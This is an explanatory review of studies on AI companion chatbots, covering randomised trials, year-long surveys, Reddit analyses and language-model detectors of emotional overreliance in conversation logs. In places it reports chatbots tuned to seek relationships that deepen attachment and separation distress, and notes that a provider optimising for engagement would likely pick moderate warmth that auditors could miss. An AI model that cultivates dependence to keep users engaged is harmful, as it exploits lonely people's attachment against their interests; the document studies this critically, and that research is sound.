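The relationship-seeking versions' early lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4. About half of the change came from ratings of these warm versions falling by 0.17 points per session, perhaps because people grew tired of them. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, which made no attempt to befriend them. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session.

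Attachment, however, grew. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with warmer versions. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. Participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, again faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which the early excitement also fades but a healthy attachment deepens and brings benefits.

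The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence of wanting than it seems, because most of it came in the last week, when "finished this week" meant losing the chatbot for good and also losing a paid task. Everyone faced the same ending, though, so this doesn't explain why distress was higher with warmer versions. People who had used relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

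A month with these versions also led people to place their chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average participant still saw it as more of a tool. Their belief that AI systems are conscious or have feelings was also 5 points stronger. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief.

Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. At high strengths, the model may put people off by showing too much emotion or claiming experiences it cannot have had. A provider that tuned its chatbot for engagement would therefore probably choose moderate warmth, and an auditor who looked only for effusive or clingy replies could miss the most effective setting.

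Giving the chatbot a memory did not make the conversations more likeable or engaging, and it had no detectable effect on health. Participants did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Memory may matter more in a year-long relationship, where there is much more to remember.

### From an odds ratio to one extra case in 23 people

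Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one in liking and one in wanting, to see whether the two diverged. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation". This figure is easy to overinterpret because the classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny rise counted as much as a large one. It is also below the roughly 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, given that wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. Liking and wanting tended to move together.

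The comparison between versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned those at random. The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so this ratio does not mean that the pattern was 28% more likely. Converting it into a number of people requires the baseline rate, which here is the share of people who showed the pattern with relationship-avoiding versions. The published results imply a baseline of about 21%, and the calculation then runs as follows:

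1. Of every 100 people, 21 show the pattern and 79 do not, so the baseline odds are 21 ÷ 79 = 0.266.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds with relationship-seeking versions: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Converting the odds back into a share gives 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or 0.044, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is to begin with. If only 2% of people already had a condition, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case for about every 180 people. The figure of 23 therefore cannot be applied to rarer and more serious outcomes, such as compulsive use.

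"Harm" is also a strong word for enjoying a chatbot a little less over a month and being a little sadder to lose it. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect twice as large or with almost none. The effect was stronger when warmth was combined with personal conversation, as it is in companion apps. There was one extra case for every 11 people in that group, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version.

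### No measurable gain in health

Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones straight after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04 and could have been chance. These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. But they compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot.

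People who discussed personal matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session trial, those who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health, while those who discussed personal matters had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

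That explanation rests on the weakest comparison in the research. The two groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. People willing to commit to 21 sessions may differ from those who sign up for one, and only the 21-session group had a month of regular activity and pay. The same caution applies to the goodbyes. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. Attachment could explain the difference, but people who stay in a study for a month could also be more inclined to say goodbye in the first place.

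### The trend across 100 models

The peak at moderate warmth matters because commercial models have been moving towards it. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points with each later year of release. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as the trial's chatbot at a strength of 0.28, between the ordinary Llama model and the version that people became most attached to.

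The prompts came from a set designed to bring out relationship-seeking, so the scores do not measure how warm the models are in everyday use. The researchers also tested the models without the personas and notifications that companies add. It is also unclear whether the trend has continued, because in tests by Huang and colleagues, several 2026 models broke far fewer rules on flattery, claims of feeling and engagement hooks than older models did.

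### Why heavier use went with worse outcomes

Another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is often cited as evidence that heavy use makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

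The conditions made very little difference to loneliness. On a scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for voice and topic were all 0.04 or less. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Even these small differences can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, and the assigned conditions affected that time. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

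Across all nine conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the month but spent slightly less time with others. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot, the season or the holidays caused these changes.

People who chose to talk for longer finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these outcomes. Suppose two participants begin the month equally lonely. In the second week, one goes through a break-up, starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night, and ends the month lonelier. The data would link heavy use to greater loneliness even though the break-up caused both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, but that cannot correct for what happened during the month.

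Studies that follow users for a year or more face the same problem. An experiment could solve it by randomly assigning how long people talk to an AI each day, for example 5 minutes or 60. In the closest experiment so far, by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of a two-week break from AI assistants did not depend on how many minutes a day people had been using them. This is a reason to doubt that time is the main cause.

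Heavy use could still help a provider decide which users to check on, because heavy users are more likely to be lonely, whether or not the chatbot is the cause. But the provider would need better evidence before claiming that limiting use would help them.

### Trials that found benefit or no harm

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports the clearest benefit, in a one-week experiment. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported how lonely they felt. The analysis covered the 314 people in the Jessie group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, or by 0.20 standard deviations. After talking to Jessie, people were also less lonely than the control group, though on three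 of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance.

The relief did not build up from day to day. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, whose members only answered questions. De Freitas, who led the research, has since described the benefit as acute rather than durable. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

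The longest trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also found a benefit, but from a different kind of product. It tested Flourish, the well-being app whose replies never discouraged users from leaving in the farewell audit. The trial randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive emotion, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, and very slightly faster with the app (standardised coefficient −0.03). Negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

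This result is provisional for several reasons. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it. The students knew whether they had the app, and those who had it may have answered more positively because they expected it to help. The paper also reports many outcomes, and most of the significant ones only just passed the usual threshold. With a strict correction for the number of tests, none of the differences in how the two groups changed over time would remain significant.

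A trial of a commercial companion app found neither benefit nor harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 online participants from the US and elsewhere to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed effects as small as those in the other trials.

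The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not after three. This might mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek others out, or left them wanting something it could not provide. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores on a standard scale of social health were no different. Here too, users' own accounts of a chatbot's effect did not match the questionnaire results.

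Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Among those who replied, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app and 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. So three weeks with a companion app did not create a habit for most people. But 6 of the 65 Replika users who replied were still talking to Replika, and any problem would be most likely to show up in a small group like this.

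Attachment can form quickly when people use an assistant for emotional purposes. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group's attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points. Dependence did not rise significantly, according to Guingrich and Graziano, and participants came to enjoy other people's company more. This supports the distinction between attachment and overreliance, at least over five weeks.

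The least favourable result for chatbots is from UBC's trial with 296 students, in which only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness. Poor design is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers based the chatbot, Sam, on principles from relationship science. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes this design. De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. The second objection may not matter much, since memory made little difference in the UK trial. The first is more serious, but it also points to an advantage of human company, which is that a fellow student can meet you for lunch and introduce you to other people.

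### Why the results differ

The table sets the trials side by side. The time with the chatbot is a rough total for the whole trial.

| Trial | Length | Time with the chatbot | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | under 2 hours | Answering questions | Lower after each chat |
| UBC | 2 weeks | a daily chat | A fellow student, or a journal | Worse than the student, no better than the journal |
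| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 3.5 hours | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2–3 hours | Colder versions | No detectable difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2.5 hours | Other modes and topics | Very small differences |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 6 hours | Usual use of AI | Not tracked |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | 0.5–2 hours | A waiting list | Slightly faster fall |

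The timing of the loneliness measurement matters as much as the length of the trial. The one-week experiment measured loneliness minutes after a conversation and found relief, while the two-week and three-week trials compared participants at the end and found no benefit. Both results can be true, since a chatbot may comfort someone every evening without making them less lonely in general. A provider that asks for a rating at the end of each chat will record only the comfort, not whether the user has become less lonely over time.

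The comparison group explains part of the remaining difference in results. Chatbots did best when compared with a waiting list or a short survey. They did no better than word games and worse than another person. This is the counterfactual problem again, because a chatbot looks better when the alternative is worse. But the comparison group doesn't explain why the chatbot in the UBC trial failed to beat writing one sentence in a journal, which is hardly more than doing nothing.

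The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers who had not gone looking for a companion. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 72% had never used a companion app, and those who had were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end. People who choose these apps may be more vulnerable, or they may be the people the apps help. Experiments that assign chatbots to people who don't particularly want them can't show which is true. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference in how much lonelier and more anxious participants felt the chatbot affected their social lives, but that group had only 31 people.

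An average can also hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose 5% of users declined substantially, by half a standard deviation, while nobody else changed. The average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of even the UK trial. The finding that relationship-seeking had no average effect on health is therefore compatible with extraction from a small group of users.

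The type of system also matters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots that ran on the same GPT-4 model with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1, while a bot limited to arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion had no effect. The companion's advantage came mostly from making people feel heard. Warmth can therefore relieve loneliness in a single conversation, although it brought no measurable gain in health over a month in the UK trial. Flourish also uses its conversations to recommend activities, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk, which may be why students with the app felt a greater sense of belonging at college.

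None of these trials closely matches long-term use of a current companion app. Most ran on older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1), and only the Replika trial used a commercial companion app with its own rewards and subscription offers. Participants also used the systems for only a short time. The most demanding trial involved six hours of use, which Ines, who talks to her companion for 20 hours a month, would reach in nine days.

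## Surveys and user records over a year or more

The longest trials of AI companions last about six weeks. To learn what happens over a year or more, researchers have to follow people who chose to use a companion and who may already have been lonelier than others. On average, heavier users report slightly lower well-being and more isolation, but nobody has established that the AI is the cause, and in some surveys users are better off.

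Three designs supply most of the evidence:

| Design | What it can show | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | Whether AI use and well-being go together | Either may have come first |
| Several surveys of the same people | Which change tends to come first | Something between surveys that affected both |
| Records of users and similar non-users, before and after adoption | Whether users' lives take a different course | A difference that the matching missed |

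### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. The survey measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. The intensity measure combined daily time with answers to other questions, such as whether the chatbots had become part of the person's routine. Well-being was the average of six ratings covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support.

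Of the 439 people, 331 still used chatbots, and those who had used them most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. People who had come for companionship or confided a lot were not detectably more or less likely to continue. But intensive users went on to confide more and to use the chatbots more for companionship. When the 331 described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, 173 mentioned some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 in the second.

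Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues found only an indirect association, which ran through later use. For intensity, the calculation is as follows:

1. People whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of participants) were typically still 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later.
2. Each standard deviation of intensity in the second survey went with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower, among people who had started with the same well-being and the same intensity.
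3. Multiplying the two gives 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03 standard deviations.

A difference of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. For companionship and confiding, the figure was −0.02. A person's well-being a year earlier was a far better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.75.

The researchers suspected that use was displacing in-person contact, so the second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person. More intensive users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of −0.02 between intensity of use and well-being through in-person contact.

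According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being, but the published coefficients support a weaker claim. After adjustment for in-person time, the association between intensity and well-being shrank from −0.08 to −0.06, so in-person time accounts for only about 30% of it. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but this does not show that it was zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, it was larger (−0.11) and stayed significant.

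The order of events is also unclear, because in-person time, later use and later well-being all come from the same survey. Suppose Ines stops going out because she prefers talking to her AI companion. This would be displacement, and she would report heavy use, little in-person time and low well-being. If her friends had instead moved away and she had turned to the app to fill her evenings, her answers would be the same, but this would be reverse causation, because the isolation came first.

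Zhang and colleagues also simulated how much people might have used chatbots at various points between the two surveys. The link with well-being was strongest when the simulated use resembled use at the end of the year and weaker when it resembled use at the start, so low well-being goes with current use more than with past use. This pattern would be expected if unhappy people turn to chatbots, but also if chatbots have an effect that soon wears off.

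Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Nearly all of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, for which there is no obvious connection with chatbots. Still, at the start, those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively and had lower well-being than those who did not. Losing heavy users who were doing well could make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers adjusted for who returned, but no adjustment can recover what happened to the people who left. The raw averages are also misleading because the second survey covers only the less satisfied group that came back. Life satisfaction averaged 5.0 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.4 in the second.

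Everyone in the study had used Character.AI for at least a month before the study began. The study can therefore compare heavier users with lighter ones, but it can't show what their lives would have been like if they had never started.

### Whether isolation or chatbot use comes first

More frequent surveys make it easier to see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Dunn was also the senior author of the UBC texting trial.

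Each survey asked people how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26% and 30% of people had used chatbots socially at each survey, and that 979 people completed all four.

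People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both effects are real, they could form a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier.

However, the evidence for the second half of the loop, in which chatbot use makes people lonelier, depends on a single survey question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

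The two measures could disagree because a feeling of isolation can change within four months, while a person's general sense of connection changes more slowly. The result from the single question could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

They also asked about major life events, in case these caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Break-ups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. A slower change that the surveys did not cover, such as a worsening illness, could still explain them.

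A six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults shows how a single survey can mislead. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) found that, at any one time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being. But it found no link between changes in this use and changes in loneliness or well-being over the six months. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. Lonelier people may also have been more inclined to ask ChatGPT for advice.

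### Replika users' posts before and after they joined

Comparing people with their earlier selves is not enough either. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of Luda Lee, a South Korean chatbot, became less lonely within two weeks and less socially anxious within four. But people often try a companion when they feel unusually bad, and many would have recovered anyway.

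*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit to add comparison groups. The researchers identified people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" on a Replika forum, then collected everything each person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika forum. They collected similar records for people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI.

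To make the groups comparable, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on their earlier activity and language, including signs of loneliness and depression. They then compared people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users.

They also compared changes rather than levels. Suppose lonely posts rise from 1% to 2% of all posts among Replika users, and from 1% to 1.4% among the people matched with them. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.6 percentage points.

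The real estimates for lonely language were similar, at 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points depending on the comparison group, or about one extra lonely post or comment in every 170 to 230. For suicidal language, the estimates were 0.6 to 1.4 points. The relative differences look much larger, at 63% to 106% for lonely language and 28% to 52% for suicidal language, because such posts are uncommon. The differences also appeared in the comparison with people who posted about ChatGPT and similar assistants, so an interest in AI does not explain them.

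The averages for each group make the loneliness result harder to interpret. Lonely language appears to have hardly changed among Replika users, while it fell in all three comparison groups. (Suicidal language did rise among Replika users.) The app may have kept Replika users from becoming less lonely, or the matching may have produced the difference. To find matches for lonely Replika users, the researchers had to pick other people who had written a lot about loneliness that year. Some of these people may have had a bad year and then returned to normal, while the Replika users may have been lonely for much longer.

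People may also join a Replika forum just as their lives begin to get worse. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but this cannot rule out a change that began around the time people joined. It is also uncertain when people started using the app, because their first forum post may come months later.

Posts are also an indirect measure of how someone feels. The researchers used software that detects words and phrases typical of forums about loneliness or suicide and was about 90% accurate in tests. Someone who joins a Replika forum may write more about loneliness because other members are discussing it. People who post about their companion may also differ from the many users who never do.

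Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, some of whom described displacement directly. One young woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough for her. She had tried to put people first but kept ending up in bed, chatting with it. A widowed man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out had used an AI character to rehearse what to say, and said it had helped. Interviews like these show that an app can replace contact with people or support it, but not how often it does either.

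### Surveys that found benefits

Some large surveys link companion use to higher well-being. Chiba University's *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) describes a survey of about 14,000 adults across Japan. People who used AI companions scored higher on life satisfaction, happiness, and a sense of purpose and meaning, and the link was stronger among lonely people and those with moderate ties to friends.

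This was a single survey, so it has the same weakness as single surveys that find harm. Happier people may be more willing to try a companion. People who got nothing from one may also have stopped using it, so the survey would not count them as users, and the remaining users would look well even if the app had helped nobody.

In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Of these students, 63% described at least one positive outcome, such as feeling less anxious or coping better with stress. Thirty students wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

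If even a few of the 30 were right, the benefit to them outweighs anything they paid, and an average loneliness score would not show it. But nobody can know what the 30 would have done without Replika, and the survey could not reach people who had given up the app or died. Maples and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to respond may not be typical, and they call for more research before drawing conclusions about whether the app works.

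Replika has also changed since 2021, when it combined a language model with scripted conversations, some written by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. These safeguards may partly explain the result, so it may not apply to a newer app without them.

The students reported little displacement. About 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people, 8% said it had displaced them, and the rest mentioned neither. This seems to contradict the Character.AI study, but the students judged Replika's effect for themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked separately about chatbot use and time with people, then looked for a link. People can overlook a slow loss of friends, but they can also notice things in their own lives that a weak correlation doesn't show, such as a friendship that began after they had practised talking to a chatbot.

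### Users who fare better or worse

These small average differences may hide groups that gain and groups that lose. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for such groups in survey data from 467 US and UK adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom used general-purpose assistants. A statistical method sorted people into five groups by how close they felt to the AI, how useful they found it and how much they thought it could feel. The table lists the groups from most detached to most attached.

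| Group | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Closeness and care (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The most attached group was the least lonely, so strong attachment to an AI is not a reliable sign that someone is isolated. However, the group had only about 30 people, and the survey cannot show whether the AI relieved their loneliness or whether people with good relationships also bond more easily with an AI.

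Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in closeness and care, but only 4% in loneliness. This is partly because the closeness questions asked how talking to the AI affected those feelings, so people who had bonded with it would tend to score high. A provider that used such questions to show that its users were thriving would mostly be measuring their attachment to the AI. Weekly hours of use did not significantly predict either outcome.

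An earlier survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were more informative. The researchers identified seven groups of users, some of which seemed to gain social confidence while others risked further isolation. Sahandi and Banks list one of these groups as "Fulfilled Dependent", which suggests that people can depend on a chatbot and still feel fulfilled.

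The role an AI plays may also matter. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums and found 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher, coach and guardian, then looked for signs of addiction in the users' posts.

AI characters in the role of romantic partner were often linked to users managing their moods with the AI (38%) and to strong attachment (15%). But disruption to users' relationships and goals was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), though users also credited these characters with practical benefits. A provider that looked for harm only among romantic characters could therefore miss much of it.

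This does not show that AI coaches are more harmful than AI lovers, because people who ask an AI to coach them may already be struggling with work or relationships. Agarwal and colleagues also inferred signs of addiction from posts rather than diagnosing anyone. On the large Character.AI forum, they sampled only popular posts, which may favour dramatic stories.

Researchers disagree most about how AI companions affect people with little human company. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. The Japanese survey also found the strongest benefits among lonely people. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, however, Zhang compares AI companionship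 to a "social snack" that relieves loneliness briefly without providing what people need in the long run.

The Guangzhou survey suggests that isolated people may do well with an AI companion until they come to depend on it, which would be one way to reconcile these findings. Among older people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even when the researchers controlled for how often they used it. But the survey measured people only once, so loneliness could also have caused the dependence.

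A chatbot can also both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports three surveys of Chinese vocational students. Students who felt supported by a chatbot in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. If these links are causal, a chatbot could comfort a shy student while making it harder for them to talk to classmates later.

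## Detecting overreliance and harm in conversation logs

Surveys depend on users to notice and report how a chatbot has affected their lives. Providers can also use language models to search millions of conversation logs for signs of overreliance or harm. In tests, these models recognise most signs of overreliance fairly well. But some of the most worrying signs are so rare that most detections of them would probably be false, and a log leaves out much of what determines whether the user is better off.

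### Separating reliance from harm

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks, by Nguyen and colleagues, lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance on an AI, drawn from 44 earlier studies. It separately lists 35 kinds of relational harm, drawn from 69 papers on relationships with people and with AI. Because the lists are separate, researchers can test whether the behaviours are associated with harm instead of assuming that they are.

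Nguyen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to real conversations. In an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, 167 had agreed to donate their chats. Some sent only screenshots, which left 155 usable transcripts from 130 people. The researchers then removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-played stories, because a line spoken in character may not express what the user feels. This left 114 conversations from 110 people.

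Three to five people independently coded each conversation, marking every user message (or "turn") that showed one of the behaviours or harms. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI. For example, a user's misery counted as relational harm if the chatbot's reply had caused it, but not if the user was only describing a miserable day at work. The coders then reviewed each other's labels and kept those that a majority supported.

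Before this review, the coders agreed reasonably well. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The median alpha was 0.73 for behaviours and 0.78 for harms. Alpha was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsive return, in which a user keeps coming back despite trying to stop.

### What the coders found

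At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but only in 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns (9.8%). Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The table lists all 14 behaviours. The last column gives the best detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Behaviour | Turns | Conversations | Best F1 score |
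|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it breaks its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Takes on emotions from its replies | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
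| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| No longer needs to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

Many of these behaviours are ordinary in a companion app. For example, telling a companion that your parents are fighting counts as sharing private life. The researchers define overreliance as reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. The four behaviours closest to that definition are compulsive return, no longer needing other people, calling the AI irreplaceable and deferring to its judgement. Together they account for 109 of the 1,711 labels, or about 6%. The 63.2% figure therefore mostly reflects ordinary use of companion apps.

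The behaviours were also unevenly distributed, with five transcripts containing 60.7% of all coded turns. The median conversation with any such behaviour had only four coded turns. An average across users would hide the few relationships where the behaviours were most frequent.

Most of the harms were bad feelings during the conversation. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He wrote that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. Another user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and she expressed growing self-hatred because she could not afford one. The advice was reasonable, so a harm label does not necessarily mean the chatbot did anything wrong. The coders found no cases of isolation or damage to a user's social network, and the only social harm they recorded was one divorce.

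At least 60 of the 72 conversations with an overreliance behaviour showed no harm, because only 12 conversations showed any harm. The harmful conversations often contained an overreliance behaviour too, but this is partly because the definitions overlap. "Emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours and "dependency" is on the list of harms, so one message could easily receive both labels.

The sample also contains few long relationships. Only 63 people's chats had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours. Some fiction also remained, including one of the 12 harmful conversations, in which the user argued with a fictional ex-partner about their break-up.

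### How the detectors work

For each behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a prompt containing a definition, an explanation of how it differs from similar behaviours, and rules for deciding. They gave each prompt to three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7), together with one user message and up to five messages on either side of it. Each model had to answer yes or no. The researchers also tried adding worked examples, turning step-by-step reasoning on or off, and taking a majority vote of the three models.

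The F1 score combines precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it flags. A detector passed if its F1 score was at least 0.70 and it did well at recognising messages without the behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup passed.

No setup detected any case of compulsive return or of no longer needing other people. There was only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to show much about whether a detector could ever recognise them. But a provider using the current detectors would miss two of the clearest signs of overreliance. Session times may be a better guide to compulsive return than what people write.

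The scores for the other behaviours are probably too high. The researchers compared at least 18 combinations of model, examples and reasoning on one set of messages, and the table above shows the best result for each behaviour on that same set. Some of the highest scores also depend on very few people. The detector for fear of losing the AI scored 0.96, but all 27 examples came from two conversations.

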